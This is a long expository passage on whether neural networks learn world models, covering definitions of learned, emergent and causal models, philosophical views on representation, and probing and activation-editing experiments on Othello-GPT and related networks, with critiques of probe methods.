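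The result also depends on how the writer keeps the record. Suppose the writer listed only the presses, as in "pressed pressed pressed", and the input had one slot for each position in the list. Adding the first slot, subtracting the second, adding the third and so on gives 1 for an odd number of presses and 0 for an even number. The lamp's state would then be linear in the input, so it would no longer count as learned, even though nothing about the room had changed.

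Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain, in roughly linear form, relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They also cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If n numbers describe a system that changes by a fixed smooth rule, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth distortion. A network could therefore appear to have learned the system's hidden state when it had only stored the last few readings. To check for this, a researcher can replace f₁ with a random computation and see whether a probe still succeeds.

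The sentiment neuron is a less clear case than the lamp. An older method, a linear classifier using sequences of up to three words, classified 91.87 per cent of the same film reviews correctly. On Yelp reviews, a linear classifier given the 500,000 most common phrases slightly beat the network, by 95.64 per cent to 95.22. If we treat phrase counts as the input, sentiment is already nearly linear in the input. But the network received single characters, and a weighted sum of those probably wouldn't do nearly as well.

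A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable has to contain the sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising. The review network, by contrast, only had to produce the next character, which doesn't reveal the sentiment. In the lamp example, the word "bright" is compatible with three of the four combinations of lamp and curtain, so no function at all can recover the combination from it. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

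A learned, emergent model may still go unused. Suppose the lamp network had a fourth activation, z₄, that was also 1 whenever the lamp was on, but the rest of the network ignored it.

Li and colleagues call a model *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, meaning that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂ from M to Y. In the lamp network, φ₂ is "or". The equation must hold for edited activations as well as those that real texts produce. On real texts, z₄ and the curtain together predict the word perfectly, and only an edit shows that z₄ does nothing. For the text with two presses and a closed curtain, the first three activations are 2, 1 and 0. If we replace the 2 and the 1 with 1 and 0, the values for a single press, the answer changes from "dark" to "bright", which is correct for a lamp that is on. With the curtain open, the same edit doesn't change the answer, which is also correct.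 So an edit that leaves the answer unchanged is not always evidence that the activations have no effect.

Few networks are likely to meet so strict a standard, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT. Under their weaker standard, a model is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect A of the output. If h is the function that picks out A, the requirement is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews were mostly favourable at 1 and unfavourable at −1. The neuron influences the tone, but the tone alone is not enough to predict the next letter. The paper gives random samples but no success rate, and one sample with the neuron fixed at −1 begins "Great little item".

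In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from the activations they gave to a sentiment classifier. On four collections of reviews, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On one collection, most random sets of 100 neurons gave better accuracy than the sentiment neuron alone. This tested the classifier rather than the network, because they didn't remove the neuron while the network was generating text. The results show that information about sentiment is spread over many activations, but they don't conflict with the evidence that the sentiment neuron affects the output.

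In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, and the accuracy of a classifier using all the final activations fell from about 92 per cent to 52. The activations apparently followed the last few words more than the reviewer's overall opinion. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. "The tone of the passage so far" may therefore describe M better than Li and colleagues' "sentiment of writer".

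Finally, a world model is *local* if it meets the requirements for only some of the world's states. Li and colleagues suspect this is the most we can hope for in a general-purpose system, which may use one internal model for stories about rooms and none for poetry.

Restricting the world can also change whether M meets the other conditions. Suppose we propose the lamp alone as M. Over all texts it isn't strictly causal, since the room may be bright or dark when the lamp is off. If we keep only the texts with a closed curtain, the lamp determines the word, but we can then infer the lamp's state from the word, so the model isn't emergent. If we keep only those with an open curtain, the word is always "bright", so the lamp has no variation in output to determine. Only the lamp and curtain together meet every condition. Even then, a network can meet them for uninteresting reasons, for instance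 if it has so many activations that a linear probe could pick out almost anything.

### Correspondence that the system exploits

Philosophers of mind reached similar conditions by asking what makes a brain state represent something else. One popular answer begins with structural correspondence, in which internal states are paired with outside things so that the relations among the states match those among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the connections between the cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings.

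Correspondences of this kind are too easy to find. Shea (2014) argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a correspondence can help determine what a state represents only if the system uses it. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match some relation among nearby objects. The colours don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Artiga (2026) uses the name "structuralism" for the view that such a mechanism is a clear case of representation because it exploits a correspondence.

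Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets two requirements for exploitation. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, which rules out the coloured neurons. The system's success must also depend on how closely that structure matches what it corresponds to outside the system. For example, patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog uses those patterns to catch flies, its success doesn't depend on their match with the asteroids.

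The sensitivity requirement is close to Li and colleagues' causal condition, but their definition has no success requirement. If we swapped the lamp network's "bright" and "dark" answers, it would be wrong every time and would still contain a causally complete world model. That seems right for some purposes, since a person who always lies also needs to know the truth. But the formal conditions alone then don't show that a world model helps the network perform its task.

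### The world or the text?

A requirement about success is hard to apply to systems that deal only in text. In the lamp network, z₁ − 2z₂ corresponds equally well to whether the lamp is on and to whether the writer has recorded an odd number of presses. The formal definition gives no reason to prefer either description, because both are simple and fit every text.

Williams argues that researchers must rule out this kind of rival explanation before they credit a language model with representing the world. Activations may match the world only because they match the statistics of text, which resemble the world. He proposes testing cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust the activations to match either the true capitals or the most common pairings more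 closely, and see which adjustment improves performance more.

No such experiment is possible in the lamp room as described, because the lamp is on exactly when the number of presses is odd. That would change if some texts mentioned that the bulb had blown. After a single press in those texts, a network whose internal state tracked the lamp would represent "off", while one whose state tracked the count would still represent "odd".

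The experiment also needs a standard of success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer, but still the most likely next word. He would judge a network trained only to predict the next word by how probable its answers are, because that is what its training rewards. If the network was later trained on human ratings, he would judge it by the facts, because that training rewards answers partly for being correct. He concludes that text-only models may well represent the world, but nobody has yet done the experiments that would show it.

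Other philosophers are more willing to answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that next-word training produces representations of how words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. In the Polish case, for example, raters who had missed the news would keep rewarding "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that next-word training can by itself favour internal states that are about the world, at least in limited domains. This is plausible in the lamp room, because the state of the lamp helps determine which word the writer uses.

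Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, rejects the idea that language models represent the world directly. He treats a language model as a tool for drawing inferences, like a city map, and asks what determines what such a tool represents. The user's intentions alone can't determine this, because someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, and it still represents Lisbon. Ruyant therefore appeals to norms of appropriate use, set by makers and by established practice. By those norms, he argues, a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its developers define when they select the training data and fine-tune the network. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines how such a conversation would go.

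He gives three reasons for thinking the target is text. Many tokens are fragments such as "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for anything in the world. Developers train the networks on text rather than measurements of the world. They also call the results language models, not world models.

These reasons have little bearing on a network's activations. The fragments are pieces of input and output, and an activation can correspond to a lamp even if no single token does. The lamp network has every feature Ruyant mentions, since its data are text, its output is a word, and its purpose is to predict what somebody will write. But it contains a state that follows the lamp and determines the answer. He may be right about what the network as a whole models, but it could still contain a world model.

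Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model's activations meet the main conditions in several theories of representation, because they carry information about the world, affect the model's behaviour, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. How well this claim holds up depends on experiments with particular networks.

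### State without dynamics

The definition covers the state but not the dynamics. The lamp network adds the two presses together in a single step. None of its activations is reserved for the lamp's state after the first press, and nothing in it corresponds to the rule that a press flips the lamp. Another network could store a single lamp value and flip it each time it read "pressed". After two entries, both networks would have the same M and satisfy every condition of the definition.

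The two networks would give different answers if the writer added a third entry. Suppose somebody presses the switch three times with the curtain closed, and we feed the extra press into the first network with the same weight as the others. Then z₁ is 3, z₂ is 2, and z₁ − 2z₂ is −1, so the network answers "dark" when the lamp is on. The flipping network answers correctly, but the definition can't distinguish it from the first network.

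Meeting the definition therefore doesn't make a network's model mechanistic in Craver's sense, which requires relations that correspond to causal relations. Adding the dynamics wouldn't be enough either. The rule that each press flips the lamp is a phenomenological law, which describes the pattern but not the wiring that produces it. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, draw a similar distinction in astronomy. Kepler's model of the planets describes their motions without the forces, but it correctly implies that Venus shows a full set of phases because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. They still count it as capturing part of what is and isn't possible in the solar system. Similarly, a network with the flipping rule could be used to predict what happens if somebody presses the switch again, but not what happens if an electrician connects a second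 switch to the same lamp.

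## What did reading and editing a network's Othello board show?

Researchers have checked most of the conditions for a world model on one small network, Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model that includes the learned, emergent and causal conditions.

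### Why the moves don't show the board

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs on the centre squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

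The record of a game lists only the squares played, not who made each move or which discs flipped. In a game that begins E3, D3, C5 (row letter, then column number), the disc on D4, one of the centre squares, starts out black. White's move to D3 flips it to white, and Black's move to C5 flips it back, but D4 never appears in the record.

You can easily tell from the record whether a square is occupied, because a disc never leaves the board, but you have to replay the game to find out the disc's colour.

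### Training the network and reading the board

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games by picking legal moves at random, then trained a network on them to predict the next move. The network had eight layers, with 512 activations per layer at each move. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the data indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time.

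To check that the network wasn't recalling whole games, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. It still predicted illegal moves in only 0.02 per cent of cases. This rules out memorising whole games as the explanation, but the network could still have learned rules of thumb about short stretches of play.

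They then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified only 1.7 per cent.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell objects that a probe this complex could itself have worked out the board from a copy of the moves. Nonlinear probes of the untrained network still got a quarter of the squares wrong, even though its activations also preserve some information about the moves. This partly answers the objection, but training might have made the moves easier to decode without the network ever computing the board.

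### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. Suppose a square holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to continue as if it were black. The probe is a known formula, so the researcher can calculate which small change to each activation would bring the probe's reading closer to "black":

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. The researcher repeats the step until the probe's output shows a black disc, then resumes the network's computation.

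The researchers edited only the activations at the latest move, in every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit.

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's top-ranked moves. They counted each illegal move on this list and each legal move missing from it as an error, so every wrong move counted twice. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game, the network's predictions before editing averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. Editing reduced the average to 0.12, or 0.06 wrong moves per board, so at least 94% of the lists were entirely correct.

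Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, such as one with an isolated disc, since every new disc has to touch one already there. Errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have done this by matching the edited board to a similar one from training, because no training game contained such a board. Its later layers must compute legal moves from the encoded discs in a way that still works for new combinations.

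Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected the network's top move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned which moves experts prefer.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes trained on the same network with these labels classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most 75 per cent when the labels were black and white.

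The reason is the same one that makes a lamp's state hard to read from two presses of a switch. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

c = p × m

The colour of a piece is the product of m and p, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. If the network encodes m and p separately, a linear probe can still identify the empty squares, but it will do no better than chance on the colour of the rest. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so the probe's accuracy should be about 53 per cent plus half of the remaining 47, or roughly 76 per cent, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

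Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so this coding lets the network use the same computation for both players.

Linear probes also make editing simpler, because each label corresponds to a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the researcher adds to the activations. Nanda and colleagues scored their edits the same way as the original experiment.

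| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit a board in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Mitchell found this much more persuasive. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

Even so, an accuracy of 99.6 per cent sounds more impressive than it is, because some discs never flip and are easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board can be predicted from who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. A linear predictor with this information was right about 80.3 per cent of squares in the "mine" and "yours" coding. Garg's own linear probe on the activations was right about 98.6 per cent. The share of the remaining gap that it closed is

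(98.6 − 80.3) / (100 − 80.3) ≈ 0.93

So the activations contain about 93 per cent of what the flips add. In the black-and-white coding, the predictor got 76.2 per cent of squares right and the linear probe got only 74.5 per cent. The original linear probes therefore gave no evidence that the network had computed any flips. Garg notes that a predictor with some rough rules for flipping would be harder for a probe to beat.

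### Guessing the network's variables

A failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description of the world. Someone who had stopped after the linear probes of 2022 would have concluded that the network had no simple code for the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for distance would see a nonlinear code, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so that may be the more natural variable, and the neuron represents it directly.

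The opposite risk is that a researcher who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that fits. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition reduces this risk by requiring a simple description. "Mine" and "yours" easily meets that requirement, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert it to black and white. The edits are a stronger safeguard, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the directions only to read the board. The fitting therefore did not ensure that adding those directions would produce the right legal moves.

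There may be more structure to find. Linear probes treat the contents of the 64 squares as unrelated facts, each with directions of its own. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead fitted one list of numbers r for each square and one list f for each label ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). Their probe scores each pairing as

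score = rᵀ B f

where B is a grid of numbers computed linearly from the activations. This probe was right about 99 per cent of squares with 52 numbers per square, whereas unrelated squares would need 64. That is only a modest saving. More strikingly, a plot of the squares' lists shows the order of the rows and columns, although the training data never state which squares are neighbours. Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit several squares at once, with almost no errors. They tried a range of strengths on every test board, however, which gave each edit several chances to work.

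The board code may not account for all of the computation behind the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final step, which turns activations into predictions, at every layer to see when the correct moves appeared. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board did. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler method may be good enough. But editing the board code still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network was still using it.

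### Other networks and other games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help, and it often made the results worse when there were few games to learn from.

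They also tested whether different models had learned similar representations. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For the random games, the scores ranged from about 0.73 to 0.97.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments, but that seems wrong. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games each and still made illegal predictions 24 to 38 per cent of the time. Two models can agree closely because both have learned the same incomplete patterns. Yuan and Søgaard also didn't edit the models' activations, so the study doesn't show that the models used what they had in common. It does show that many kinds of network can learn to predict legal moves.

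The evidence from chess and mazes is closer to the original experiment. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on human chess games and read the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Deleting a piece from the network's internal board raised the share of its moves that were legal on the edited board from about 41 to 92 per cent. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, changed a network's path through a maze by editing its internal record of which squares were connected. They found that adding a connection worked better than removing one.

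### Changing a disc and changing a rule

The Othello edits test whether the network can predict which moves would be legal if, say, a white disc were black. It does so correctly on nearly every board, including boards that no legal game could produce. The edits don't show what would happen if the flipping rule were different, for instance if players could trap discs along rows and columns but not diagonals, because changing a disc changes the state of the board but not the rules.

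The experiments also checked only the next move, so they don't show whether the network would flip the right discs if the game continued from the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) similarly distinguishes tracking the state of the world from grasping the principles that connect the facts. Othello-GPT is good evidence of tracking.

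There is some evidence that the network also encodes changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for whether a disc had flipped on the latest move. When they subtracted it from the activations, the predictions shifted towards those for a board on which the disc hadn't flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. But a disc having just flipped is a result of the rule, not the rule itself. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay a long game one move at a time and must compute the flips in some other way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for that method in individual neurons that behave like small rules.

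Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of play more directly. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps no discs, or because only the other player could make it. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish these three kinds of illegal move. They then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how much the network's activations changed from one turn to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

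Finding a code for legality is weaker evidence than the edits to the board. The network was trained to predict legal moves, so such a code is hardly emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing the activations can make the network break a particular rule, and they leave that to future work.

### Networks that learn two sets of rules

To find out what happens when the rules change, researchers need a network that has learned more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks with Othello-GPT's design, each on a mix of ordinary Othello and one of three variants.

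| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two end discs of a trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear, a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and the starting position is different |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled |

Chawla and colleagues fitted one set of probes to ordinary Othello and another to the variant, within the same network. When they used the ordinary probes to edit boards in NoMidFlip and DelFlank games, the edits worked almost as well as those made with the variant's own probes. The network had apparently learned one code for the board and used it under both sets of rules. That code is therefore at least partly separate from the rules that change the board, as in a program that stores a grid and applies different rules to it.

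The scrambled game, Iago, tests whether the code depends on particular tokens. The probe directions for Othello and Iago were initially unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even random directions to about 0.68, so only the difference between 0.68 and 0.98 is evidence that the code doesn't depend on particular tokens.

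A further test is harder to pass by flexibility alone. They fitted a single rotation to activations from all the layers, then gave the network new games of ordinary Othello and rotated its activations partway through. They scored its predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P gives the true probabilities of the next move, Q gives the network's, and U gives every move an equal probability. D measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. As moves in the scrambled game, the network's predictions scored −2.9 without the rotation, but applying the rotation at any of the first seven layers made them nearly perfect.

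The test with scrambled tokens shows that the code doesn't depend on which token stands for which square. But it doesn't distinguish a board from a set of patterns in the moves, because scrambling the tokens leaves those patterns intact under new names. A network that had learned only the patterns could also have learned them in two matching forms. The evidence that the code is a board still comes from the probes and edits.

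NoMidFlip comes closest to testing the flipping rule. If a move traps three discs in a line, all three flip in ordinary Othello, but in NoMidFlip the middle one keeps its colour. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games and lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components, in the fourth and fifth layers, that affects which game the network's predictions follow. They edited these components on lists of moves that were legal in both games, and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Before the edit, 48 per cent of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. The same kind of edit to another component in the fifth layer made no difference.

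This partly answers the question about a different flipping rule, since the researchers changed which rules the network followed without changing the moves it had read. But they may not have changed how it flipped discs. When they pushed the fifth layer's activations along a single direction for NoMidFlip, the network predicted more moves that fitted that game, but probes read the NoMidFlip board about as accurately as before. The network already seems to encode both boards from such lists of moves, so the edit probably changed which board it used to choose a move.

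DelFlank gives a better example of an edit that affects how the network computes the board. Long lists of moves that fit both Othello and DelFlank are extremely rare in training, and the network mostly encoded the Othello board for them. Probes identified only 67 per cent of squares on the DelFlank board correctly at the fifth layer. This rose to 77 per cent after an edit at the second layer in favour of DelFlank. The later layers had started to compute a board closer to the DelFlank one, although still with many mistakes.

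In each case the network had already learned both sets of rules from 20 million games, and the edits selected between them. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once, always on an equal mixture of the two games. A harder test would be to make the network follow a rule from neither game, such as flipping only the trapped disc nearest to the new one. A researcher would have to find the part of the network that carries out the flipping rule and change it so that it produced the correct new board.

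## Could a network with no world model pass the same tests?

Researchers found evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board by fitting probes to its activations and then editing those activations. Both methods rely on a function that the researcher chooses, and a researcher with enough freedom in that choice can get impressive results from almost any network.

### Fitting coin tosses

Suppose a network has three activations, with these values for three sentences:

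| Sentence | Activations |
|---|---|
| The kettle boiled | 1, 1, 0 |
| Rain fell | 0, 1, 1 |
| Anna slept | 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose each sentence is labelled by a coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the results are 1, 0, 0, a linear probe with the weights 0, 1 and −1 reproduces them exactly. For 0, 1, 0 the weights are −1, 1 and 0, and for 0, 0, 1 they are 1, −1 and 1. Adding the sets of weights for whichever sentences came up heads gives the weights for any other result. A probe on the activations can therefore fit all eight possible outcomes, even though the coin has nothing to do with the sentences.

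The same thing happens whenever there are at least as many activations as examples, unless the activations for one example are a weighted sum of those for others. A probe that only has to put each example on the right side of a threshold can fit more examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover proved that a threshold probe with *d* weights can fit exactly half of all the ways of dividing 2*d* examples into two groups, if the examples have no special arrangement. Othello-GPT has 512 activations in a layer, so 2*d* is 1,024 examples.

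On a fourth sentence, the coin-toss probe would predict the toss correctly only half the time. Researchers therefore test probes on inputs they did not use for fitting, and the Othello probes passed that test.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Most words in a probe's test sentences also appear in its training sentences, so a probe can do well by memorising facts about words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes to ELMo, a language network from 2018, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. They then created a control task by assigning each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "ran" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising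 its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large neural network did almost equally well on the real labels, but the large network could also memorise most of the random ones, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a neural-network probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3).

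A flexible probe can also combine facts that the network keeps separate. The neural-network probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself.

A second baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's representations of single words but replaced the layers that combine them with random, untrained ones. A linear probe got 96.3 per cent of the real labels right on the untrained layers and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second trained layer. The difference was larger on the random labels, where the probe got about 76 per cent right on the untrained layers and 65 per cent on the trained one, so it apparently relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer.

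Random layers can do surprisingly well because they may happen to compute something useful. In the example of the lamp and the curtain, a linear probe can't read the lamp's state from the two presses, x₁ and x₂. Suppose an untrained network passes on both of these and has one more activation with arbitrary weights:

z = max(0, 0.7x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 1)

The activation z is 0.6 if somebody pressed the switch both times and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − (10/3)z is therefore 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. This means a linear probe can read the lamp's state perfectly from an untrained network, and a wide random layer is likely to contain many activations that would work in place of z. Only a comparison with an untrained network of the same design can show how much of a probe's success is due to training. Othello-GPT did well in that comparison, since nonlinear probes misread far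 more squares before training than after.

Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for such a task would be a list of words and their labels, with a default guess for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels was substantially lower with a random network than with a trained one. So accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang designed the task to measure the probe alone.

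Researchers still use control tasks. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised words, but the property might have been easy to read from the input. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

### When the input already contains the answer

Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if a function as simple as the one that finds it in the network can't also find it in the input. Raw counts of which words occur together, for example, have so many dimensions that a linear map from them to almost any description of moderate size trivially exists, so the criterion would exclude such descriptions. Takens's theorem concerns a subtler case, in which a few successive readings of one quantity contain a system's whole state.

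Consider a weight bobbing up and down on a spring. Two numbers describe its state, the height and the velocity. Suppose a network receives only the height, six times in each cycle:

1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, …

A single reading of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the weight passes that height on the way down and again on the way up. Two successive readings remove the ambiguity. If we measure the velocity in units that make its greatest value 1, then

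velocity = (2 × next height − present height) / √3

The velocity is about −0.87 if 0.5 is followed by −0.5, and about 0.87 if it is followed by 1. A network can predict the next reading perfectly by storing the last two and subtracting the earlier from the later. A linear probe can also read the velocity at the time of the earlier reading perfectly from the network's activations, even though the network only stores and subtracts its inputs.

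Two readings are enough here because the motion is simple. For a state of n numbers, the theorem gives 2n + 1 readings as enough. When n is 1 and the state moves around a loop, plotting pairs of successive readings gives a curve on a flat page, which may cross itself like a figure of eight. Two different states produce the same pair of readings at the crossing, and a slight change to the curve only moves the crossing. With three readings, the curve lies in three-dimensional space, where a slight change can separate the two strands. A crossing there is a coincidence, and the same is true in 2n + 1 dimensions for larger n. The theorem excludes such coincidences, along with useless quantities such as one that never changes.

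The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because text doesn't follow a fixed smooth rule. It matters for networks trained on physical measurements, where the last few readings may already contain any hidden state a probe finds.

The obvious check is to fit the same kind of probe to the input, but the comparison may be unfair because a probe on 500 activations has a hundred times as many weights as a probe on five input readings. Li and colleagues' check with a random computation avoids this problem if the random computation gives the probe as many numbers as the network does.

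### Swapping internal states

Tests that edit the network should be harder to pass by accident, because the output has to change in the right way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether a proposed algorithm describes a network. If edits to the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

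They illustrate the test with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and otherwise "false". One algorithm for solving it records whether each pair matches in two intermediate variables, then checks whether the variables are equal. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The test runs the network on another input whose first pair doesn't match, copies the activations that supposedly represent this fact, and pastes them into the run on the original input. If the network uses this algorithm, it should now answer "true", because both variables indicate a mismatch.

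A swap like this is an interchange intervention. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

interchange intervention accuracy = matching answers / swaps tried

With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ways to choose an input and another to copy from. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and the network gave the right answer after every swap.

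In networks that learned a version of the puzzle through training, researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two variables. They found the variables only after a rotation, which replaces the activations with an equal number of weighted sums, like turning the axes of a graph. More generally, the researcher chooses a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. To make a swap, the researcher applies φ to the activations from both inputs, copies some of the new numbers from one list to the other, and reverses φ to get back to ordinary activations.

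A computer adjusts φ until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. This is an important difference from the Othello experiments, where Nanda and colleagues fitted their directions only to read the board.

### Any network, any algorithm

A network could answer the question about the lamp and the curtain by lookup. There are eight possible records, because each of the two presses either happened or didn't and the curtain is either open or closed. The network has one activation for each record, which is 1 when the input matches that record and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is "bright" for six of the records and "dark" for the other two. The network outputs the word whose records have the larger total activation, without any part of it computing whether the lamp is on.

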